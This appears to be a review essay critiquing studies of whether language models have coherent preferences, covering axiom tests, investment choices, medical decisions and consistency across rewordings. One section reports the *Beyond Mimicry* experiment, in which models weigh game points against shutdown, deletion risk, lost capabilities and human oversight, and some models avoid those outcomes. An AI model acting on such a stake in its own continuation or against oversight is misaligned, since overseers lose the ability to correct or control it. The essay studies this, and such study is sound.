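Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent", and always gave their most likely answer, so random sampling could not cause violations. To test continuity, the researchers offered a choice between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of the $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the sure $20 to the gamble and did not switch back. To test independence, they checked whether a preference stayed the same when they mixed both options with the same third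 gamble.

Tak's team found, across model families and sizes, that models that reason before answering complied more often than models that do not. The study does not attribute compliance to model size. The researchers call the use of non-reasoning models in economic settings "fundamentally ungrounded". If they are right, the single-letter answers in *Utility Engineering* would also be a poor basis for utilities.

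Some of the tests are too easy to support such a strong conclusion, or measure something else. The continuity and independence prompts tell the model to maximize its monetary gain, so there is a correct answer and little room for the model's own preferences. In the sample independence question, both gambles pay $10 with a 33% chance, and otherwise one pays $30 and the other $20, so a model can answer correctly without weighing any probabilities. The completeness test counts a violation when swapping the options changes the model's answer, so it partly measures position effects.

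Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning models tend to maximize expected money even without being told to. For Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B, the fitted utility of money was nearly linear, and the model used the stated probabilities with little distortion. Reasoning may help because the model treats the choice as a textbook problem and applies the textbook rule. That would make its choices about money coherent, but there is no such rule for comparing a kayak with a job as a fry cook.

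The reasoning the team publishes does not always match the choice either. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that an AI cannot receive money and concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

### Choices between investments

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests twelve models that answer without reasoning. They choose between two investments, each described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. The authors, Buchanan and Foster, fit the utility function

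V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

in which a higher β means more aversion to risk. Consider an investment with an 8% return and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 14% and 35%. At β = 0.004, their estimate for GPT-4o mini, the riskier investment has the higher utility, at 8.3 against 6.1. At 0.007, the estimate for GPT-4o, the safer one wins by 4.8 to 4.1.

All twelve models were averse to risk and always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both counts. Depending on the model, between 86% and 100% of the tested chains of choices were transitive, with Claude 4.5 Haiku the lowest. The good fit is consistent with expected utility but is a weak test of it, because μ² is usually small next to σ² in these menus. A rule that simply penalized variance would therefore fit almost as well, and such a rule generally violates the independence axiom.

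The models did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition despite its similar name. It requires the odds of choosing one investment over another to stay the same when a third option, worse than both, is added. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means no change.

The paper does not claim a trend with size, but two model families appear at two sizes each.

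| Measure | Qwen3, 8B to 14B | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the utility function (R²) | 0.889 to 0.936 | 0.886 to 0.939 |
| Transitivity | 0.957 to 0.983 | 0.994 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.644 to 0.322 | 0.920 to 0.763 |
| Strength of preference (κ) | 0.311 to 0.632 | 0.039 to 0.162 |

In both families, the larger model has a better utility fit but looks less coherent when an irrelevant option is added. Its higher κ, shown in the last row, probably explains most of this. κ measures how strongly a difference in utility moves the log-odds of a choice, so it is closely related to decisiveness. The independence score depends on the absolute change in log-odds. If a third option moves a choice probability from 88% to 73%, the score is 0.54. If a model's log-odds are twice as large and shrink by the same proportion, the probability changes less, from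 98% to 88%, but the score is only 0.24. As a rough check, scaling up the smaller models' log-odds shifts in proportion to κ predicts scores of 0.36 for Qwen3 14B and 0.68 for Llama 3.1 70B. The actual scores are 0.32 and 0.76. Two comparisons are too few to establish a trend, but they show how greater decisiveness can raise one measure of coherence and lower another.

### Costs implied by medical decisions

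The tests described so far either state the probabilities or leave them implicit. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead asked models for their own probabilities in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate conversations, how likely a particular condition was and whether the model would diagnose it, rule it out, or defer the decision. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants.

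From these answers, the researchers estimate the loss the model implicitly assigns to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral. Suppose these losses are 1, 4 and 0.5, and the model gives a 30% chance of illness. The expected loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so a consistent model defers. The consistency score is the share of cases in which the model makes the choice with the lowest expected loss, given its own probability and the estimated losses.

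| Model | Description only | With the model's own probability added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% |

More reasoning made GPT-5 less consistent when it saw only the description and more consistent when the prompt repeated its earlier probability estimate. One explanation is that a reasoning model calculates expected costs well when given a probability, but does not produce and use the same probability unprompted. The study covers four models from three developers and does not test for a trend with scale.

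The perfect score also needs careful interpretation, because Yamin and colleagues estimate the utility penalties for deferring and for a wrong diagnosis separately for each kind of prompt. Adding a probability to the prompt changed these estimates substantially, making the penalty for deferring larger relative to the one for a wrong diagnosis. So GPT-5 with high reasoning acts like an expected utility maximizer within each kind of prompt but does not keep the same utilities across them. Some high scores may also be easy to achieve. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a very low penalty for deferring explains without any fine weighing of risks.

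The team also used the costs estimated from the original decisions to predict how much better a model would do, by the benchmark's costs, with accurate probabilities in the prompt. The predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. When the researchers used the costs estimated from the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75. A utility function that describes one set of choices well may therefore not describe another, even when the patients are the same.

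### Tests that exhaust the data

Testing selected axioms can miss inconsistencies in combinations of choices that were not tested. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes checks from economics that do not have this gap. If a model passes one, some utility function of the relevant kind explains every choice in the data, and no further test of the same choices can show otherwise. The function need not be unique, and the preferences it describes could be terrible.

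One of these checks uses shopping budgets. Suppose apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and a model with $10 buys two apples and four oranges. The prices then swap, and it buys four apples and two oranges. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. Economists measure such a contradiction by how much the budgets must shrink to remove it. Here that is 20%, which gives an efficiency score of 0.8. Andrews notes that in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997, better than human subjects. But the study used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and he argues that richer settings may be more demanding.

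Another check tests beliefs and utilities together. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry, and that it does not enjoy risk for its own sake. If it buys more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost twice as much, it must think rain is at least twice as likely. If it then buys more dry tickets than rain ones when the prices are equal, it must think rain is no more likely than dry weather, so no single belief explains both purchases. This kind of check also penalizes ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which Tak and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B and which some people consider sensible.

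Andrews reports no measurements of his own, so his paper has no data on trends with scale or reasoning. He found no study that had run the joint test of beliefs and utilities on a language model.

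## Checking that a better version of an option wins more often

A model that would rather make someone happy for ten minutes than save an alligator's life should also choose ten minutes of greater happiness over saving the alligator. Utility fit does not test this. Elena Ajayi, Angelica Chowdhury and Seth Lazar test it in *Incoherent Values?* by improving or worsening one option in small steps and checking whether its win rate rises or falls accordingly. They conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent, and that coherence does not emerge with scale. But their measures differ on whether coherence improves with scale, and the main one can be too harsh as well as too lenient.

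### How the ladders work

The team took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, varying a single property. This gives a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. In one example from the slides that accompany *Incoherent Values?*, the original is "A human is happy for ten minutes" and the property is how intense the happiness is. The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

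Many outcomes don't allow this. The team dropped sums of money, which differ only in quantity, and yes-or-no events such as the abolition of the Electoral College. It also dropped outcomes where neither direction is clearly better, such as growth in the number of Hindus. That left 146 ladders, and human reviewers picked 35 for revision.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited the ladders in three ways. First, it compared every pair of steps in both orders. In 123 ladders, it preferred the better step at least 95% of the time, which was the threshold for passing. It also ranked all seven steps at once, and put 109 ladders in exactly the intended order. Finally, it judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and the team kept the other 115 because the evidence against them was weak. One hundred ladders survived all three checks, but for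 at least 91 of them it remains unclear whether every step changes only the intended property.

Each model then chose between every step of each ladder and each of 30 fixed outcomes from other categories. It answered each question 20 times, ten with the options in each order, giving about 420,000 answers per model. Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed outcome gives a curve of seven win rates, for a total of 3,000 curves per model.

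The team measures the results in five ways:

- Within-ladder accuracy is how often a model prefers the better of two steps from the same ladder.
- Strict monotonicity, the main measure, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.
- Isotonic R² is how closely a curve matches the nearest curve that never changes direction, where 1 is a perfect match.
- The Jonckheere-Terpstra test checks whether a model picks the ladder option significantly more often as the steps improve. The team reports the share of curves that pass.
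- Held-out AUC is how well a regression on the step number and the fixed outcome predicts choices that the team left out of the fitting. It is the chance that the regression gives a higher probability to a trial in which the model picked the ladder option than to one in which it didn't, so guessing scores 50%.

The fixed outcomes alone can predict many choices, because some win much more often than others. The team therefore repeats the regression with shuffled step numbers to get a baseline.

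### Different answers about the same models

Averaged over 16 configurations, within-ladder accuracy is 97.3%, isotonic R² is 0.93, and 77.2% of curves have a significant upward trend. The AUC is 91.8%, compared with 66.4% for a shuffled baseline. These results suggest that models respond to the steps in a fairly orderly way, although only 59.5% of curves are strictly monotone.

The measures also give conflicting results about model size. The team tested three versions of GPT-5.4, which it calls Nano, Mini and Standard, with reasoning off and on. The names imply their order by size, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes GPT-5.4 as larger than mini.

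| Measure | Nano, off | Mini, off | Standard, off | Nano, on | Mini, on | Standard, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-ladder accuracy | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Strict monotonicity | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |
| Isotonic R² | 0.853 | 0.932 | 0.880 | 0.928 | 0.962 | 0.914 |
| Curves with a significant trend | 86.1% | 82.3% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 70.0% | 66.3% |
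| Held-out AUC | 85.4% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| Shuffled AUC | 61.5% | 67.5% | 72.9% | 67.9% | 70.5% | 71.7% |

With reasoning off, within-ladder accuracy rises with model size, but the share of significant trends falls and strict monotonicity peaks at Mini. Strict monotonicity also tracks size poorly across families. Ministral, with three billion parameters, scores 58.2% without reasoning, about the same as GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning.

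Models agree with the ladders almost perfectly when they compare two steps directly. Ajayi and colleagues argue that a dip in the win rate therefore contradicts the model's own preferences. For example, a model has a preference cycle if it prefers step 5 to step 4, step 4 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 5.

However, a dip produces a cycle only if the win rate crosses 50%. If the win rate falls from 80% at step 4 to 70% at step 5, the model still prefers both steps to saving the alligator, and one ranking fits all its majority choices. The dip violates strong stochastic transitivity but not the more lenient weak utility model. So a strict monotonicity of 59.5% does not mean that the other 40.5% of curves contain a cycle.

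### What strict monotonicity rewards and punishes

The hypothetical curves below show how the measures treat different patterns. Each curve lists the win rates from step 1 to step 7, with 20 answers per step.

| Win rates (%) | Strictly monotone? | Isotonic R² | Significant trend? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 35, 50, 45, 75, 90 | No | 0.997 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 100, 0, 100, 100, 100 | No | 0.71 | Yes |
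| 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 | No | 0.13 | No |
| 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | Yes | Undefined | No |

The first curve follows the ladder closely but fails because of one answer out of 140. The second contains a complete reversal and gets the same failing result. In the third, the model almost always picks the fixed outcome, and one stray answer makes the curve fail.

The last curve passes, but a model that always answered "A" regardless of the options would produce it every time, and so would have a strict monotonicity of 100%. A model that chose at random would score close to zero, even though neither model has any preferences.

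Andrews recommends continuous measures of how far choices depart from an axiom, because a pass-or-fail test gives trivial and serious violations the same result. Isotonic R² is continuous, but it compares each curve's deviations with the curve's own variation, so it heavily penalizes stray answers in nearly flat curves. A simpler measure would be the number of percentage points the win rates must move to remove every dip. The first curve would need two win rates to move by 2.5 points each, and the second would need two to move by 50 points each.

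### Flat curves and Opus 4.6

Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest strict monotonicity, at 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves have a significant upward trend. At least 22% of its curves therefore never fall but also have no significant rise. Such curves must be nearly flat, and the team notes that Opus's average curves are notably flat.

A flat curve can be coherent. If Opus cares far more about saving the alligator than about anyone's ten minutes of happiness, the ladder option should win 0% of the time at every step. But such a curve gives no evidence about whether Opus values the steps in the right order. Some of the flat curves may also sit at 50%. A position effect or incomparability could explain that, but indifference could not, because Opus would stop being indifferent as soon as the ladder option improved. The average curves don't distinguish these cases.

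The ranking changes if a curve has to rise significantly as well as never fall. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super with reasoning off is only sixth on strict monotonicity, at 71.9%, but 89.6% of its curves have a significant trend. At least 61.5% of them must therefore meet both conditions, while for Opus with reasoning the figure can't exceed 58.0%. (Opus may also have had an advantage on the original measure, because it wrote the ladders.)

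The shuffled AUC suggests that lopsided pairs explain many of the flat curves. It is highest for the two Opus configurations, at about 76%, so the fixed outcome alone predicts many of Opus's choices. With reasoning off, it rises from 61.5% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 72.9% for GPT-5.4 Standard. The fall in significant trends across the same three models may therefore reflect more lopsided choices rather than less coherence.

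That doesn't explain why Standard is less monotone than Mini. Having more flat curves should raise the score if the curves are exactly flat and lower it if they contain stray answers. Real reversals could also cause the drop, and none of the five measures distinguishes between these possibilities.

### Near-ties at temperature 0

Sampling noise would make strict monotonicity even harder to satisfy. Suppose a model's true win rates rise from 20% to 80% in steps of ten percentage points. With 20 independent answers per step, the measured curve would have at least one dip more than 70% of the time.

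The team avoided most of this noise by running every trial at temperature 0. For models that answer without reasoning, the 20 trials are then little more than two distinct trials, one for each order. As a result, the size of a dip in the win rate is a poor measure of how much the model's preference changed. The win rate drops from 100% to 0% if the probability of picking the ladder option slips from 51% to 49% in both orders, but stays at 100% if that probability falls from 99% to 60%.

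Ajayi and colleagues observe that most win rates are close to 0% or 100%, and describe the models as decisively making inconsistent choices. But temperature 0 would produce such extreme win rates even if a model were nearly undecided. Some dips may be strong reversals and others near-ties, and reading the answer probabilities directly would show which.

The trend test solves one of the two problems by detecting the flat curves that strict monotonicity passes. It doesn't show whether a dip matters, and it treats repeated answers as independent evidence. Suppose a model always picks the fixed outcome, except that at step 7 it picks the ladder option in one of the two orders. The test counts ten favourable answers at the top step and finds a highly significant trend. If the ten are copies of one answer, there is only one favourable answer out of 14, and it would land on the top step by chance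 one time in seven.

The AUC test uses choices the regression has not seen, and its shuffled baseline shows how much the step number adds. The test is good evidence that models respond to the ladders, because the step number significantly improved prediction for about 95% of them after correction for multiple tests. But the regression assumes that each step changes the log-odds by the same amount, and it can predict well even when many curves contain a dip. The paper also defines checks for whether dips exceed sampling noise, but does not report their results.

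The measures diverge widely for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without chat training. Only 10.1% of its curves are strictly monotone, against 79.5% for the chat-trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid with reasoning off. Yet the base model's isotonic R² is 0.964, and 87.4% of its curves have a significant trend. The paper's supplement attributes the low score to strong trends in the wrong direction, but this can explain at most about an eighth of the curves, because the trend test counts only upward trends. The team scored the base model from its answer probabilities, which can reveal dips far too small to show up in twenty answers. This may account for much of the gap between the two models. The slides cite that gap as support for the view that a base model contains many possible personas and later training selects among them.

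### Reasoning, distillation and topic

Turning reasoning on raises strict monotonicity by 32.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for Standard. Nano with reasoning scores well above Standard without it, so Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning matters more than scale. But Opus 4.6 gains only 4.1 points and Nemotron 2.1, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid loses 8.8.

Reasoning also reduces the share of curves with a significant trend in all six of these models, so some of the gain may come from curves without one. Such curves could account for the entire gain in Mini and Standard, but not in Nano. Even if all of them passed with reasoning on and none passed with it off, the share of Nano's curves that are monotone and have a trend would still have risen by about ten points.

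The team also capped GPT-5.4's output at 150 or 200 tokens with reasoning on, compared with 3,000 for the other reasoning models. If the cap included hidden reasoning, it would have cut off longer deliberations before they reached an answer. The team discarded responses without a readable answer, so the results would exclude those cases.

The team conjectures that Mini beats Standard because distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, makes the smaller model more coherent. The paper doesn't show that OpenAI made Mini this way. Nano should benefit too if OpenAI distilled it, but it scores below Standard with reasoning off and about the same with reasoning on. The team acknowledges that the idea needs more research.

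It also finds that coherence varies by topic. With reasoning on, average strict monotonicity is 89% for life and species but 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. The team suggests that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which would be greater on contested subjects. That is plausible, but these averages come from only four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion. A single badly ordered step in the religion ladder could make all thirty of a model's curves on that subject fail the test.

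### Raising the cost of a choice

Researchers can also make an option gradually worse. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, told eight models to maximize their points in a game where choosing 1, 2 or 3 earns that many points. In five scenarios, choosing 3 also has a drawback for the model, rated from 0 to 10: human oversight, less computing power, loss of capabilities, shutdown, or a risk of deletion. In a sixth scenario, choosing 2 earns the model free time. Each model answered 50 times at each of the eleven levels, and nothing actually happened to it.

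In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, the level of the penalty or reward had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose 3. The team counted 15 of these with a switching point, a level within the tested range at which the fitted probability of choosing 3 crosses 50%, though its results table appears to list 16. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, accepted a deletion risk of up to 40% for the extra point but refused at 50% and above.

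The team concludes that only five combinations show meaningful preference coherence and 26 show no trade-off. Flat curves count against a model here but in its favour in *Incoherent Values?*, and neither convention is reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices did not vary with the level in any scenario, and the team interprets this as a lack of preferences. But a model told to maximize its points could coherently choose 3 every time.

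Mikaelson and colleagues also label most curves with any reversal "unstable". They rate GPT-4o's trade-off as "weak" for this reason, even though its rate of choosing 3 ranged from 0% to 100% as the risk of deletion changed.

The effect size also depends on where a model switches, because it compares levels 0 to 5 with levels 6 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 took the 3 points only when the risk of deletion was zero, and its effect size is 0.58. Sonnet 4.5 switched just as cleanly, but between levels 4 and 5, and its effect size is 2.89.

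To test whether models avoid penalties only to protect future points, the researchers added a line saying that this was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results hardly changed. GPT-5's response to losing capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the team takes as evidence that it had been protecting future points. But the coefficient only moved from −0.20 to −0.16, and the team collected a fifth as many answers in this version, a small enough sample to explain the lost significance.

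Newer models are not consistently more responsive. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded significantly in all six scenarios and Gemini 1.5 Pro in none, but GPT-4o responded in all six and its successor GPT-5 in four. In three scenarios, GPT-5's rate of choosing 3 varied by no more than six percentage points. GPT-5 may have weaker preferences about what happens to it than GPT-4o, or it may follow the instruction to maximize points more closely.

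## Asking the same question in different words

Tests of rewording consistency change how a question is asked but keep the options the same, so the model's choice should stay the same too. Researchers paraphrase the question, translate it, add typos, or replace the labels "A" and "B" with "1" and "2". *Incoherent Values?* instead changes an option and checks whether the model's choice shifts in the right direction. Larger models usually change their answers less when a question is reworded, but not in every model family, and some of the improvement may come from how researchers score consistency.

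### Three ways to score a change

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) sets two standards for a reworded question: the model should give the same answer, and its scores for all the possible answers should stay stable. A model can meet either standard and fail the other. Suppose researchers use two wordings to ask a model to choose between a horse and a kayak. The last column of the table below gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

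| Picks the horse, first wording | Picks the horse, second wording | Same majority answer? | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | No | 0.0003 |
| 95% | 55% | Yes | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0% | No | 1 |

A score based on majority answers gives the first and third rows the same result and misses the second. The divergence orders the rows more sensibly, but it is very small when a model that is close to undecided reverses its answer.

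Scores based on agreement also depend on the number of wordings. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of wordings that produce the most common answer as its score. A model that picked between two answers at random would average 75% on this score with three wordings and 62% with ten.

The third approach is to fit utilities separately for each wording and correlate the results. Correlations close to 1 sound more reassuring than they are. If two sets of normally distributed utilities correlate at r, the share of pairs that both sets rank the same way is

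1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0.95, 89.9% of pairs keep their order. With 500 outcomes, roughly 12,600 of the 124,750 pairs reverse. Even at r = 0.99, 4.5% of pairs reverse. Most reversals are between outcomes with similar utilities. At r = 0.95, two outcomes whose utilities are a tenth of a standard deviation apart under the first wording have a 41% chance of reversing under the second, compared with 1.6% for outcomes a full standard deviation apart.

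A correlation is also unaffected by any change that stretches or shifts all the utilities together. If a new wording halved every utility gap between outcomes, the model would become much less decisive, but the correlation would still be 1.

### The checks in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues used correlations to test whether their utilities depend on the way they asked. They made five kinds of change:

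- Language: they translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- Syntax: they altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos.
- Framing: they asked, for example, which choice the model "would select" instead of which it preferred.
- Labels: they replaced A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, or 1 and 2.
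- Context: they put the question after a long software engineering task.

The team describes the correlations as high in all five. But it ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so we can't tell from them whether consistency across rewordings rises with scale. Its baseline is random utilities, which should correlate with the real ones at about zero. A stricter baseline would be the correlation between different models. If GPT-4o's Arabic utilities were no closer to its English ones than another model's English utilities are, the high correlation would be little evidence of anything specific to GPT-4o.

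In the context check, the team also followed seven outcomes through ten stages of a growing software task and found minimal drift. For GPT-4o mini, the fitted slopes ranged from −0.06 to 0.07. If these are changes per stage, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 by the last stage. The scale runs from roughly −3 to 3, so a change of that size is enough to reorder outcomes that started close together.

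*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) examines how much money a model requires before it accepts an inconvenience on a user's behalf. Switching the prompt from English to another language almost always raised the amount, in some cases a hundredfold. The only exceptions were GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese. This is compatible with a high correlation in *Utility Engineering*. If translation changed the value of money relative to everything else, only the few outcomes that involve money would move, and the correlation across all 500 would hardly change. But the measured tradeoff between money and comfort would be very different.

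### An earlier benchmark of value questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, built a larger test of this kind. Their dataset has about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting each paraphrase and translation separately. GPT-4 generated the topics, questions and paraphrases. The researchers compared answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They also gave the controversial American questions to 165 people, of whom 81 answered paraphrases and 84 related questions.

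For each group of questions, the team found the distribution closest to all of the model's answers and measured the answers' average distance from it. A score of 0 means the answers were identical, and a model that switches between yes and no with complete certainty scores about 0.46. The large models, with 34 billion parameters or more, were relatively consistent on all four comparisons, and at least as consistent as human subjects on the two that included them. Across related questions, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and the human subjects averaged 0.29. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

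The comparison with people is uneven, because the researchers had answer probabilities for the models but only yes-or-no answers for the people. If a model leans 60% towards yes on every paraphrase, it gets a perfect score. A person with the same lean who sometimes says yes and sometimes no gets a poor one. (On the other hand, people may notice that they are reading paraphrases and repeat themselves.)

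Moore and colleagues also found that base models are generally more consistent than the versions fine-tuned for chat. The base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12 across related questions, with scores on individual topics between 0.07 and 0.20. Chat training may make a model's values less stable, or the base model may only look consistent because it rarely commits to an answer. The team's ceiling of 0.46 implies that they take the square root of the divergence. On that scale, a model that alternates between 35% and 65% yes scores only about 0.11, slightly more consistent than the Llama 3 base model, even though its majority answer reverses every time. Counting how often the majority answer changes would help to separate the two explanations.

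The study did not test for a trend with scale, because the smaller models had trouble formatting their answers.

### Sensitivity and model size

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) come closest to testing how model size affects answers to value questions, in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each model answered the original and 11 altered versions of every question, 25 times per version. The alterations included typos, synonyms, paraphrases and changes to the answer scale. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced exactly the same distribution of answers in more than half of cases, while Llama 3.2 1B did so in fewer than 5%. Even the largest models were sensitive to paraphrasing.

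Requiring an exact match is a strict test for a model whose answers vary anyway. If a model has a 90% chance of giving one answer and a 10% chance of giving another, regardless of wording, two batches of 25 answers will match exactly only 19% of the time. If the chance of the first answer is 60%, they will match about 12% of the time. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models also vary more when asked the identical question repeatedly, so these models would fail more often even if the wording had no effect. The trend accurately describes the answers, but it mixes sensitivity to wording with ordinary variation.

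In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) avoided most of that variation by using temperature 0 in their scale analysis. They gave two personality questionnaires, with 71 statements in total, to 23 open models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5, with their earlier answers still in the conversation, and the team shuffled the statements 250 times. Ratings of the same statement varied significantly less in larger models, but even above 400 billion parameters the standard deviation was more than 0.3. A model that answered 4 nine times in ten and 5 otherwise would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

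The pattern was different for paraphrasing, which added significantly to the variation from shuffling in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters but not in the 19 smaller ones. The smaller models' ratings may already have moved so much with the order that new wording made little further difference. Four models are also too few to say much about large models in general. Tosato and colleagues suggest caution about the main trend too, because larger models give more extreme ratings, and a model that rates itself 5 on helpfulness has less room to vary.

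Most other evidence about size comes from questions with correct answers. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, changing only details such as letter case and separators. They hid different combinations of words to find out how each combination affects the model's confidence in the correct answer. In the sentence "He is a green hand", for example, the joint effect of "green" and "hand" is

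v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

where v is the log-odds of the correct answer with only those words visible. (A "green hand" is a beginner, so the words mean more together than separately.) The sensitivity score measures how much such effects change with the format. It fell as models grew within each series. The lowest score, 1.27 out of a possible 2, belonged to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

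Qin's team found the same trend with paraphrases and open-ended tasks. But the score measures changes in the model's internal calculation, and most of the important effects were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. The team also found that fine-tuned models are less sensitive than base models, the opposite of what Moore and colleagues report. The studies used different questions and scores, so their findings may not conflict.

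Studies that measure how much accuracy varies between prompts disagree about the effect of model size. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the format of questions about images. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work on text prompts and cites a 2024 result from Cao and colleagues on Llama 2.

| Model family | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
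|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B and 32B | Deviation in accuracy | 7.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 3, smaller version and 27B | Deviation in accuracy | 3.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B and 70B | Standard deviation across prompts | 0.133 | 0.156 |

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* concludes that the instability does not vanish with scale. *EconEvals* (2025), which tests economic decisions, instead cites a 2024 study by Zhuo and colleagues in which robustness rises with scale. The six large models it tested changed relatively little when the names of people in the prompt were swapped. In *DeFrame*'s (2026) tests of five models with 30 to 72 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate and less biased, but differences between positive and negative framings of a question remained.

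### Problems with borrowing from accuracy research

Variation in accuracy across wordings is a poor measure of consistency, because a model can get different questions right under each wording and keep the same total. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma 2 on science questions with 12 prompt templates. When another model judged the answers, Gemma's accuracy had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point across templates. But when people checked the answers to a sample of 50 questions, they found that Gemma was right under some templates and wrong under others on 14% of the sample.

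Hua's main finding is that rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity. The usual method compares the probabilities of fixed answer options and can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. With that method, the standard deviation of Gemma's accuracy was 28 points. Small models often follow formatting instructions badly, so some of their apparent sensitivity may be a failure to answer in the required form. Hua and colleagues did not test whether sensitivity changes with model size.

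The method of reading answers matters for opinions too. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several methods on simulated survey respondents. Models with one to three billion parameters often gave inconsistent answers when the researchers reversed or relabelled the answer scale. Methods based on token probabilities showed little agreement at any model size.

Questions about facts may also make models look more consistent than questions about preferences would. Kamal's team tested both kinds on four model families at temperature 0. Averaged over all changes, consistency was 0.849 for questions with a correct answer and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values. For paraphrases alone, the figures were 0.938 and 0.888. When a question has a correct answer, the model can reach the same answer from different wordings. The team did not report model sizes.

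In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompt changed scores on a values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, relative to their mean, but decisions in concrete scenarios by only 2.5%. Asking a model to choose between described actions may therefore give steadier results than asking what it values.

### When a different answer is reasonable

To tell whether rewording a question affects a model's answer, researchers need to know how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured both rates on 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Verdicts changed 7.5% of the time after small edits to the text, but they also changed 4% to 13% of the time when the text was identical, so the edits may have had no effect. Retelling the story from another point of view changed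 24.3% of verdicts, well above that range.

Those changes are less clearly inconsistent. Someone describing their own quarrel has a reason to leave things out, so a careful reader might trust their account less than a neutral account. The study describes point of view as a cue that can change what the model infers about the situation. Similar doubts apply to some of the checks in *Utility Engineering*. A person might prefer a horse but choose the $10 because she has no stable, and a question in Korean suggests a different reader than a question in Spanish does. More capable models may notice more of these cues, so their answers could change more often for good reasons.

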